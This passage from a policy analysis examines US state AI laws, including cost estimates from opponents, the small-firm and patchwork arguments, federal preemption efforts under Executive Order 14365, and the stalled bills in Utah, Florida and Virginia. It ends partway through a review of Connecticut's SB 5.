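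The 1 percent figure also applies to companies on which the law placed few new requirements. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to the state's existing law on discrimination in insurance. Young and colleagues still predicted that higher costs in insurance would lead to nearly 2,600 fewer jobs.

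Their estimate for personnel decisions is easier to connect to the law's requirements. They cite figures from the research firm Gartner showing that companies spend $2,810 per employee on human resources each year, 8.4 percent of it on technology. A 10 percent rise in that technology spending would add about $24 per employee, or $4,700 a year for the 200-employee Denver property company. The 10 percent is still an assumption, but readers can at least judge whether it is plausible.

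The study also contains mistakes. Its summary describes $8.9 billion as lost personal income, but the main text gives that amount as lost business sales and puts lost personal income at $4.1 billion. The methods section calls the GDPR an AI regulation, although it is a general privacy law.

The higher job estimate spread without the assumptions behind it. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion column, cites an estimate that the law put 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion at risk. Venture capital accounts for fewer than 800 of those jobs, which the totals alone do not show. A similar estimate from Florida's James Madison Institute put the cost of AI regulation to that state at $38 billion. Young and colleagues themselves describe that estimate as resting solely on an assumed 1 percent loss of productivity.

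### Did companies or investors leave?

The same Colorado Sun column also cites a 2026 report from the Colorado Chamber Foundation, which is linked to the state's business lobby, for the claim that the law helped cause a "tech-exodus". The column describes companies of all sizes rethinking plans to invest and build in Colorado. That could do damage, but a company that reconsiders an expansion has not necessarily left the state. Companies could also have had other reasons, such as interest rates, housing costs or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would have to compare Colorado with similar states that had no such law.

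Kovacevich warned of a "ghost town" in Virginia but did not name a company that planned to leave. The bill was not yet law, so he couldn't point to departures from Virginia, but he also named none from Colorado, which had enacted a similar law ten months earlier.

Moving out of state would have done little for many developers. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* explains that the bill applied to developers of high-risk systems "offered, sold, or otherwise made available in Virginia." A company that moved its headquarters from Richmond to Nashville would have had the same duties as long as it kept its Virginia customers. Elon Musk's xAI had no office in Colorado and still thought the Colorado law applied to it. To avoid such a law, a developer would have to give up its customers in the state. Consumers there would have fewer products, but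 the developer's jobs could stay where they were.

Opponents also cited Europe as a warning. The R Street Institute's *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* argued that regulation had made it "almost impossible to name any major digital technology companies" on the continent. That is an exaggeration, since Spotify and SAP are European. American companies such as Google and Amazon became dominant long before the GDPR. But research on the GDPR gives the claim some support. Besides the fall in venture deals, Young and colleagues cite a study that found many mobile apps left the market and the number of new ones fell by half shortly after the law took effect. Regulation can reduce investment and new products, but whether a much narrower state law would do so noticeably is untested.

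California offers an early test of the claim for frontier safety laws. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the next month Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, announced a $30 billion funding round. Investors were evidently still willing to invest heavily in a company the law covers. The AI boom could still have hidden a small effect of the law. SB 53 is also lighter than SB 1047, which OpenAI had warned would drive engineers away, so its first year cannot show what SB 1047 would have done.

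### Small firms and the costs their suppliers pass on

Small firms have a good argument that fixed compliance costs burden them more than large firms. An impact assessment takes about the same work whether a company uses an AI tool on 50 applicants or 50,000. If the assessment costs $20,000, the small company pays $400 per applicant and the large one pays 40 cents. The Connecticut business association CBIA objected in *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* that companies would have to repeat the assessment every year even if the tool had barely changed.

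Colorado's law and Connecticut's 2024 bill eased this burden for many deployers with fewer than 50 employees, but Virginia's HB 2094 did not, so the claim was stronger in Virginia. CSIS also warned that HB 2094 placed more of the burden on deployers, which are often small organizations, than on the developers that understand the technology best. It gave the example of a public school having to follow a 50-page technical standard. The bill did not apply to government bodies, so it would not have covered a public school, but a small private school might have had the same trouble.

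The Colorado exemption helped only deployers, so a ten-person start-up that built a tenant-scoring tool would have had the same duties as a large developer. Young and colleagues expected the burden to be greatest for start-ups and small developers in human resources and finance, where AI tools often affect important decisions.

An exempt firm can also pay indirectly if its suppliers raise their prices. If a large vendor spends $500,000 a year on testing and documentation and passes all of it on to 1,000 customers, each pays an extra $500. A start-up with the same costs and 20 customers would have to charge each an extra $25,000, so it would probably lose them to the large vendor. This supports Kovacevich's argument that compliance costs favor companies such as Google, at least when large and small developers have the same duties. The small landlord who buys the tool would usually pay only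 modestly more, as long as a large vendor sells one.

The vendor's spending also saves its customers some work, because they can rely on its documentation. Without that documentation, a landlord who wanted to know whether a tool discriminated would have to hire an expert or go without an answer.

A bill with lighter duties can cover more small firms. When Connecticut's senators removed the main duties from SB 2 in May 2025, they also removed nearly all the exemptions, according to CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025). The amended bill would have required every business to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system. A bakery with an ordering chatbot would have been covered for the first time, though it could have complied by adding a sentence to its website.

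There is good evidence that equal duties burden small firms more than large ones, but no good measure of how much more. The claim applies least to frontier safety bills such as SB 1047, because the cost thresholds excluded nearly all start-ups.

### Many laws or conflicting laws?

The patchwork argument combines two costs. Following many laws costs money even if they are identical, because a company has to read each one, file separate reports and answer to several attorneys general. Differences between the laws can add a second cost by forcing a company to repeat its work or change its product.

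A property company that operates in ten states might pay $30,000 for an impact assessment. If all ten states accept the same assessment and each also requires $3,000 of local paperwork, the company pays $60,000. If each state requires its own assessment as well as the paperwork, it pays $330,000. The extra $270,000 comes from differences between the laws, and states could avoid it by accepting the same assessment, without repealing any of the laws.

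Sponsors tried to align their bills across states by using shared definitions. BSA, a software trade group, also encouraged Colorado's legislators to keep SB 24-205 aligned with Connecticut's SB 2. Virginia's provision on reusing assessments would have reduced duplication further, but the states' tests for human involvement still differed.

Laws that differ in strictness do not necessarily conflict. If Colorado requires an appeal and Virginia does not, a company can obey both laws by offering an appeal in both states, though it will spend more than Virginia's law requires. The laws would conflict if, for example, one state required a company to correct for racial differences in a tool's scores and another prohibited it. Such conflicts are possible, but the high-risk bills were too similar for them to be common.

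Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told CIO Dive that the volume of bills threatened "enormous compliance costs, especially for smaller technology entrepreneurs". But most of those bills never became law, and few would have applied to private companies generally. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, found only 56 bills with that scope in an IAPP tracker, six of which had passed by July 2025.

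Winters and Weiland also answered the claim that California and New York would set the rules for everyone. States that Donald Trump won in 2024 accounted for 42 percent of all state AI bills in 2025 and 62 percent of those signed into law. These numbers show that the patchwork was much smaller in 2025 than opponents implied, but it could have grown if more bills had passed. One demanding law in a state as large as California can also affect a national company more than a dozen task forces do.

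State privacy laws give some idea of what happens when many states pass general laws. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), Castro, Dascoli and Diebold of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that supports technology-friendly policy, estimated that 50 separate laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. But by 2025 only 19 states had such laws. Most shared one framework, so a company that complied in Virginia could reuse much of its work elsewhere. The estimate assumed a situation that did not arise, although companies still had to track the differences between the 19 laws.

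Frontier safety laws seem to be developing in a similar way. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and finds that all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws apply only to a small number of large developers, so there is little risk of paperwork overwhelming a small firm.

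By October 2026, the complaint had spread to cities. The New York City Council was considering ten AI proposals, and Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, told it on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that a majority of New York State's small businesses were concerned about a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. A survey of concern doesn't measure cost, but city rules would give companies more to follow even if every state had the same law.

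Frequent revisions can also be expensive, even in a single state. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its act only weeks before the start date. A company that had prepared early would have paid for risk programs and assessments that the new law did not require.

### Is existing law enough?

Discrimination law already applies to decisions made with software. After the Virginia veto, the law firm Ogletree Deakins reminded employers that they could still be liable if an AI tool produced biased hiring decisions. In Massachusetts, for example, renters who used housing vouchers sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, alleging that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2024 the company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for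 five years unless independent experts validated the scores.

The case supports Kovacevich's advice to "just enforce the laws already on the books," but it also shows that enforcement depends on applicants knowing that software was involved. Mary Louis, the lead plaintiff, could sue because the building's managers told her that a screening service had rejected her application. Many rejected applicants never find out, and the notice duties in HB 2094 and Colorado's law would have informed more of them.

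According to Andrews, Brianna January of Chamber of Progress argued that the same rules should apply online and offline because it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from the data used to train a system or from the person who signs off on its decision. Her point about consistency is reasonable, but that difficulty is also a reason to require records. If a developer documented its training data and a landlord documented how staff used the scores, a court would have a better chance of finding out where the discrimination started.

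Some opponents also argued that the new laws would go beyond existing ones. The Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* objected that Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination "departs substantially from current anti-discrimination law." If so, the law was not redundant. Different opponents made the redundancy argument, so none of them necessarily contradicted themselves, but a governor can't fully accept both arguments about the same provision.

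Existing law is also less useful when the government does not enforce it. In April 2025, a month after Youngkin's veto, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize cases based on disparate impact, the kind of claim best suited to challenging a biased scoring tool. Individuals can still bring such cases under several laws, but they have to find the evidence themselves. States can enforce their own civil rights laws, although these vary in how they treat unintentional discrimination.

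The claim that existing law already covers the harms is partly right for high-risk bills, since existing law bans most of the discrimination they target but seldom requires advance checks or notice. The claim is much weaker for frontier safety bills, because laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection do not generally require a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Victims of a catastrophe could sue afterwards, but a lawsuit can't undo mass casualties, and the damages could be more than the company is worth.

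### The missing estimates of harm avoided

A cost estimate can't show whether a law is worthwhile unless someone also estimates its benefits. Young and colleagues acknowledge that they generally left out effects on consumers. The figures from Chamber of Progress and the Virginia Institute for Public Policy also cover only costs.

Official estimates did not fill the gap. A fiscal statement from the Virginia Legislative Information System estimated that HB 2094 would cost the state $425,475 a year for three additional staff in the attorney general's office. The estimate excluded costs to businesses and benefits to applicants. The fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2024) gave a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation, but the revenue from penalties could not be predicted. Two years later, Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules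 under its replacement law would cost businesses, and asked for one before the rules became final. The request was fair, and the same analysis could have estimated the benefits.

Supporters of the bills offered little evidence of their own. A reply to Kovacevich in Cardinal News (2025) said Colorado had set "a strong precedent" for balancing technological progress with public safety, although the Colorado law was then almost a year from taking effect and could not yet have protected anyone.

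If HB 2094 had cost $29 million a year, it would have had to prevent 2,900 wrongful rejections a year to break even, assuming each one prevented saved someone $10,000 in lost wages, higher rent or a worse loan. If each saved only $1,000, the bill would have had to prevent 29,000. At a cost of $290 million a year, both numbers would be ten times higher.

These benefits would be hard to measure even with good data. When a landlord wrongly rejects one tenant, another usually gets the apartment, so part of the first person's loss is someone else's gain. The net financial benefit of preventing the rejection is therefore smaller than the benefit to the rejected tenant. But civil rights laws exist mainly because such rejections are unfair, and a dollar total doesn't measure that unfairness.

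The same calculation for a frontier safety bill depends on the probability of a disaster. A law that cost developers $20 million a year would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. Nobody can measure a change that small in the risk of something that has never happened. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could therefore agree on the bill's cost and still disagree about whether it was worth the money.

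## How the threat of federal preemption stops state bills

Between May 2025 and December 2026, Congress considered several proposals to override state AI laws and passed none. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. Within three months, legislators in Utah, Florida and Virginia had dropped AI bills at least partly because of federal pressure, although the administration had not yet sued a state under the order or withheld any money.

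### What can override a state law

*Federal preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find *implied* preemption, for example when a company cannot obey both a state law and a federal one. A federal agency can override state law only with binding rules that Congress has empowered it to make.

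Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution itself, as xAI asked a court to do in Colorado. One ground is the *dormant commerce clause*, a rule that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. It bars states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It cannot cancel a state law unless Congress or the Constitution gives the president that power, and no statute does so for AI. The law firm ZwillGen therefore told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted. But a president can order officials to sue states, attach conditions to grants and draft bills for Congress, and Trump's order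 gave all three instructions.

### Congress rejects a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to a large budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without replacing them with federal rules. Colorado could not have enforced its AI act until 2035. The House passed the budget bill by one vote.

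A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but every provision must affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants. A compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise failed.

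Supporters tried again that autumn with the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. By early December, congressional leaders had left preemption out of it. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) counts the budget and defense bills as the two failed attempts before the administration's own plan.

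The administration argued that preemption was needed to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills. Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 through 2025 and found that only 33 of them (12 percent), from 12 states, specifically regulated developers or deployers. Hayden does not oppose a federal standard, but thinks Congress should preempt state law narrowly and let states adopt stronger protections for children and consumers.

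### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* on December 11, 2025, about a week after the defense bill attempt failed. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. According to *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the task force could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal law or is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment." LawAI, a legal research institute, reads this as permission to use any legal theory the department can find, though the task force still has to persuade a judge.

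The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) explains that the list had to include at least two kinds of law, those that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The first description was aimed at laws on algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado's was the only state law named in Trump's order.

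States on the list would lose some of their money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion. The administration changed the program's rules in June 2025 to favor cheaper projects, which left a surplus. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) puts the surplus at $22.5 billion, while other accounts put it at $21 billion. States had hoped to spend these *non-deployment funds* on things like training workers and helping people get online.

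This condition is open to legal challenge. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants must be clear and relate to the grant's purpose. The order addresses this by requiring officials to explain how differing state AI laws undermine broadband networks, but the connection is weak. A law on tenant scores, for example, does not make it harder to lay cable. The Senate had also just removed a similar condition from the budget bill, which makes it harder to argue that Congress wanted broadband money used this way, though it does not settle what the 2021 law allows.

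The order names child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI as areas that a federal law should leave to the states. In the order, these exceptions apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to recommend to Congress, not to the task force, the list or the broadband condition. However, the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to the Associated Press report *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026).

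### How much of the order the administration carried out

| Instruction | Due | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Task force to challenge state laws | January 2026 | Created January 9; the Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| List of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Still pending in early March |
| Notice on broadband money | March 11 | Delayed; states still waiting for guidance on September 30 |
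| Federal Trade Commission statement on preemption | March 11 | Proposed on July 1 |
| Recommendations for a federal law | No date | Published March 20 |

The task force exists because of a Justice Department memo cited by S&P Global Market Intelligence. In June, Levy reported no sign that the White House had challenged a state AI law in court, but the department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April. In August, it supported xAI in a suit against Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people. The department filed a statement of interest in that case, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

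The Minnesota filing is hard to reconcile with the administration's promise to leave consumer protection alone, because a state could reasonably have expected that promise to cover a law against fake nude images.

The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 review of the year's federal actions, mentions no such list. The broadband notice was also due on March 11, but on March 6 the agency that runs the program postponed it to review comments and consult state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

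In September, the agency announced that some of the surplus would go to homes and businesses that still lacked service, but *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that further guidance would have to wait. At the end of the month, states were still asking how they could use the rest, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). Stateside found it unclear how the Commerce Department would enforce the AI condition.

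The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 on July 1 to seek comment on a proposed statement that takes a different route to preemption. The statement treats a law like Colorado's 2024 act as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. It follows the executive order's reasoning that if a state makes a company change a model's truthful output to avoid discrimination, the changed output deceives people, which federal law bans.

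Applied to a tenant-scoring tool, this argument treats the original score as the truth, when it is a prediction that a firm may make both fairer and more accurate by removing a misleading factor. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. An agency uses a policy statement to explain how it reads the law, but the statement does not bind courts, so a judge would have to accept the theory before any state law was preempted.

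### Utah: a one-sentence memo

Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, is the clearest case of federal pressure without a federal law. Its sponsor was Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who later won a state senate primary. He often cited the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

Utah's HB 286 combined light frontier AI safety rules with child protection. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), it would have required large AI companies to review catastrophic risks and harms to children, publish plans to address both, and report safety incidents to Utah's AI policy office. It would also have imposed civil penalties on companies that didn't comply and given legal protection to employees who reported safety concerns. The bill resembled the laws California and New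 York passed in 2025.

A Utah House committee recommended HB 286 in late January 2026. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which said the office was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The memo gave no legal argument and did not mention the order's task force or broadband money.

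UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reports that a few days later House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside during floor debate. The House never took a final vote.

People involved disagreed about what the memo meant. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported AI safety rules, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. Fiefia told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of a partnership, not an attempt to shut the bill down. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain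 them.

KUER also reports that the bill had made no progress since the beginning of February, more than a week before the memo. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* reports that White House officials had held several private conversations with Fiefia over two weeks, urging him not to advance the bill and offering no changes that would make it acceptable. Those talks probably began at about the time the bill stopped moving, so the delay could reflect White House influence, doubts among House leaders, or both.

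Fiefia's friendlier account deserves some skepticism, because he still needed the cooperation of Republican leaders and planned to bring the bill back. McKay also had a reason to blame Washington, since doing so made the bill's failure look less like a judgment by Utah's legislators. The timing and Schultz's comment make White House pressure the most likely main cause, though they don't prove the House would otherwise have passed the bill.

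The White House had no formal role in Utah's process and relied on Republican legislators' reluctance to oppose a Republican president. Officials offered no amendments, so Fiefia had nothing to bargain over, unlike James Maroney in Connecticut. A veto threat does not explain the Utah bill's failure, since Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said publicly that states should regulate AI and that he would act against companies selling "sexualized chatbots to kids." In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont could make a vote pointless by refusing to sign the bill.

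### Florida: a speaker who agreed with the president

Florida's AI Bill of Rights had the support of Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, and passed the state Senate in early March 2026. It would have given parents control over their children's access to companion chatbots and required companies to tell consumers when they were talking to AI. House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it to a vote, saying Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge of AI regulation. DeSantis replied that the federal government was not acting.

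Perez's stated reason fits the preemption explanation, but he had been fighting with DeSantis over other policies since early 2025. He may have welcomed a reason to block one of the governor's priorities while siding with the president. The White House's position at least made his refusal easier to defend among Republicans, even though Trump's order proposed leaving children's use of chatbots to the states.

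That week, fifty Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about pressure on lawmakers in Utah and elsewhere. One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was rewriting his bill, which would have denied AI systems legal personhood. He told Axios that he would ask the White House for its views once the bill was ready. If other sponsors do the same, some federal influence will show up only as changes in the text of bills that pass.

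### Virginia: money the state might lose

Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* reports that Virginia's Democratic majority tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills in early 2026, "partly due to concerns about losing access to federal broadband dollars." By then, the best-known obstacle to AI bills in the state was gone. Glenn Youngkin, who had vetoed HB 2094 the year before, left office in January, and a Democrat succeeded him.

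Even an uncertain threat can be enough to stop a bill. The $22.5 billion surplus, divided equally among the 56 states and territories in the program, would come to about $400 million each, though Virginia's actual share may be much larger or smaller. If legislators saw even a 5 percent chance that a new AI law would cost their state $400 million, the expected loss would be $20 million. The harm from waiting a year is harder to estimate, and many of the people who would be harmed don't know that an AI tool affects them.

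The missing list probably made legislators more cautious. If the Commerce Department had published it on time, Virginia's legislators could have seen which kinds of law the administration considered onerous and kept the safer bills. Without it, almost any AI bill might have put money at risk. The order told officials to list existing laws, so a state with none could avoid the danger by waiting. Colorado and California already had laws that were likely to be listed, so another bill would have added less risk for them.

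This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Utah. Pluribus News calls the broadband money only part of the reason, and legislatures drop many bills every year. The dozen or so bills also covered different subjects, and some might have failed without any federal threat.

### States that legislated anyway

Despite these failures, legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that Republicans sponsored some of them. By mid-June, both Republican-led and Democratic-led states, including Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Colorado and Connecticut, had restricted chatbots. Even after the memo, Republican-led Utah joined Connecticut and Washington in requiring developers to embed data that shows whether AI made or altered an image or video.

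Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a frontier safety bill that went further than HB 286, adding independent audits to the requirements of the California and New York laws. Its sponsor, the Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat: "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent."

The threat of preemption could have stopped bills after legislators introduced them, so an increase in bills does not prove that it had no effect. Brennen counted about a tenth fewer laws enacted by July 1 than by the same date a year earlier. The threat may have had a modest effect, or the drop may be ordinary variation between years.

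The threat may have affected which kinds of bills passed more than how many. Many of the 2026 laws protect children or require companies to disclose that they use AI, and the White House had promised to leave at least the child-protection laws alone. Levy also notes that states had stepped back from broader bills, including those on bias. But governors began that retreat before any federal threat.

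Governors had stopped Connecticut's first SB 2 and California's SB 1047 in 2024 and Virginia's HB 2094 in March 2025, all before House Republicans proposed the moratorium that May. Among the best-known failures, only Connecticut's second attempt died while Congress was debating the moratorium, when the state House let the bill die in June. Accounts of that failure emphasize Lamont and business groups. The threat of federal preemption therefore can't explain why comprehensive bills began to fail, though it may have discouraged sponsors from trying again.

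### From a White House framework to a bill

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendations that the order had called for. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. It also recommended protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." They had no legal force, and Congress did not pass a law based on them.

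Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal in the House on June 4. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the laws that Trahan's office expected the draft to affect. These included California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, part of its law on marking AI-generated content, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

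Unlike the moratorium, this draft would have replaced some of the state rules it removed with federal standards. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that broke the safety rules could have owed up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

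Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. Under a federal *ceiling*, states can't go beyond the federal rule. Under a *floor*, they can add protection but can't offer less. The difference matters most to a state like Illinois. If the federal law required only a published safety plan, the two approaches would work as follows:

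| State law on frontier developers | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan and an outside audit | Federal plan only | Federal plan and the state's audit |
| Weaker than the federal law | Federal plan | Federal plan |
| None | Federal plan | Federal plan |

Key members of both parties criticized the draft. Obernolte and Trahan later sponsored the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has narrower preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws to AI, regulate deployers and users, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

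The Denver landlord's duties under Colorado's new law would probably survive, because the landlord is a deployer. It is less certain that the software firm's duties would. Colorado requires the firm to document its tool's known limitations and risks, and a court that read "developer" broadly might count this as transparency about risk. The wording of a preemption clause can therefore greatly affect laws that have little to do with catastrophes.

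### The Senate talks and the midterms

In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. It would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report from September. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published the text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many.

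The proposed duty resembles the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but the power to block a release goes further. The proposal shows that some supporters of preemption were willing to accept strict rules for the largest developers, as long as the federal government set them. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that consensus was elusive and Trump still opposed regulation.

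The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the *lame duck* session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

Democrats then won both chambers in the midterms. On November 19, Trahan published an explanation of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand. That would address much of Carson's objection, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state law might require faster incident reports than the federal law but omit an audit that the federal law requires.

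In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says the new Congress could bring a federal standard but expects that it will not end the patchwork of state rules. Any bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. He has asked for a national standard that removes state rules, while the bill's Democratic sponsor now wants one that keeps the stronger ones. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither. If both chambers do not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

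## What later laws on automated decisions kept and dropped

Texas in 2025, and Connecticut and California in 2026, enacted *successor laws*, which are narrower laws on a subject where a broader bill had failed. None contains the duty of reasonable care that was central to Connecticut's SB 2 and Virginia's HB 2094, and Colorado's replacement act dropped it too. The states instead enacted measures ranging from a notice for job applicants to a ban on firing people based solely on software output.

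### Connecticut SB 5

SB 5 passed the Connecticut Senate 32–4 on April 21, 2026, and the House 131–17 on May 1, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on May 27 as Public Act 26-15. The Senate had passed the weakened SB 2 by the same vote a year earlier, but in 2026 House leaders also called a vote and Lamont was willing to sign.

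The final text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), is 74 pages long. Most of it concerns AI, but it also restricts social media feeds for minors.

From October 1, 2027, employers must give written notice before they use an automated tool's output as a substantial factor in hiring, promoting, disciplining or dismissing someone. If a Hartford hospital ranks nursing applicants with software, it must tell them the tool's trade name and purpose, what personal data it will use, where the data came from and how the tool will assess it. The software firm must give the hospital the information it needs for the notice, and can agree by contract to send the notices itself. Decisions about scheduling and productivity monitoring are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules.

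The act also amends the state's employment discrimination law. Employers can't defend themselves by blaming the tool, and a court may consider whether they tested it for bias. The act doesn't require testing, but the law firm Shipman & Goodwin points out that it still matters for this reason. Testing could also hurt an employer, because the court may consider the results and how the employer responded.

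From January 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user, must try to detect signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence and refer the user to help. If users could mistake the chatbot for a person, the company must remind minors every hour and adults every three hours that it is AI. For users under 18, companies must also take measures to prevent sexual or romantic conversations and manipulation, such as a chatbot that acts lonely when a child tries to log off.

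**Synthetic media.** Companies whose image, audio or video generators have more than a million monthly users must embed *provenance data*, which is information in the file about where the content came from. They must do this only as far as is commercially and technically reasonable. Consumers must be able to use the data to check whether AI made the content, but the act doesn't require a visible label.

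Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations can't punish employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also have an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company of that size, but the attorney general can also seek a court order.

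**Training and jobs.** A new Connecticut AI Academy must offer online courses, including some for small businesses and teenagers. Employers that file a federal notice of mass layoffs must tell the state whether AI or another technological change contributed to the layoffs.

### Does SB 5 require risk assessments?

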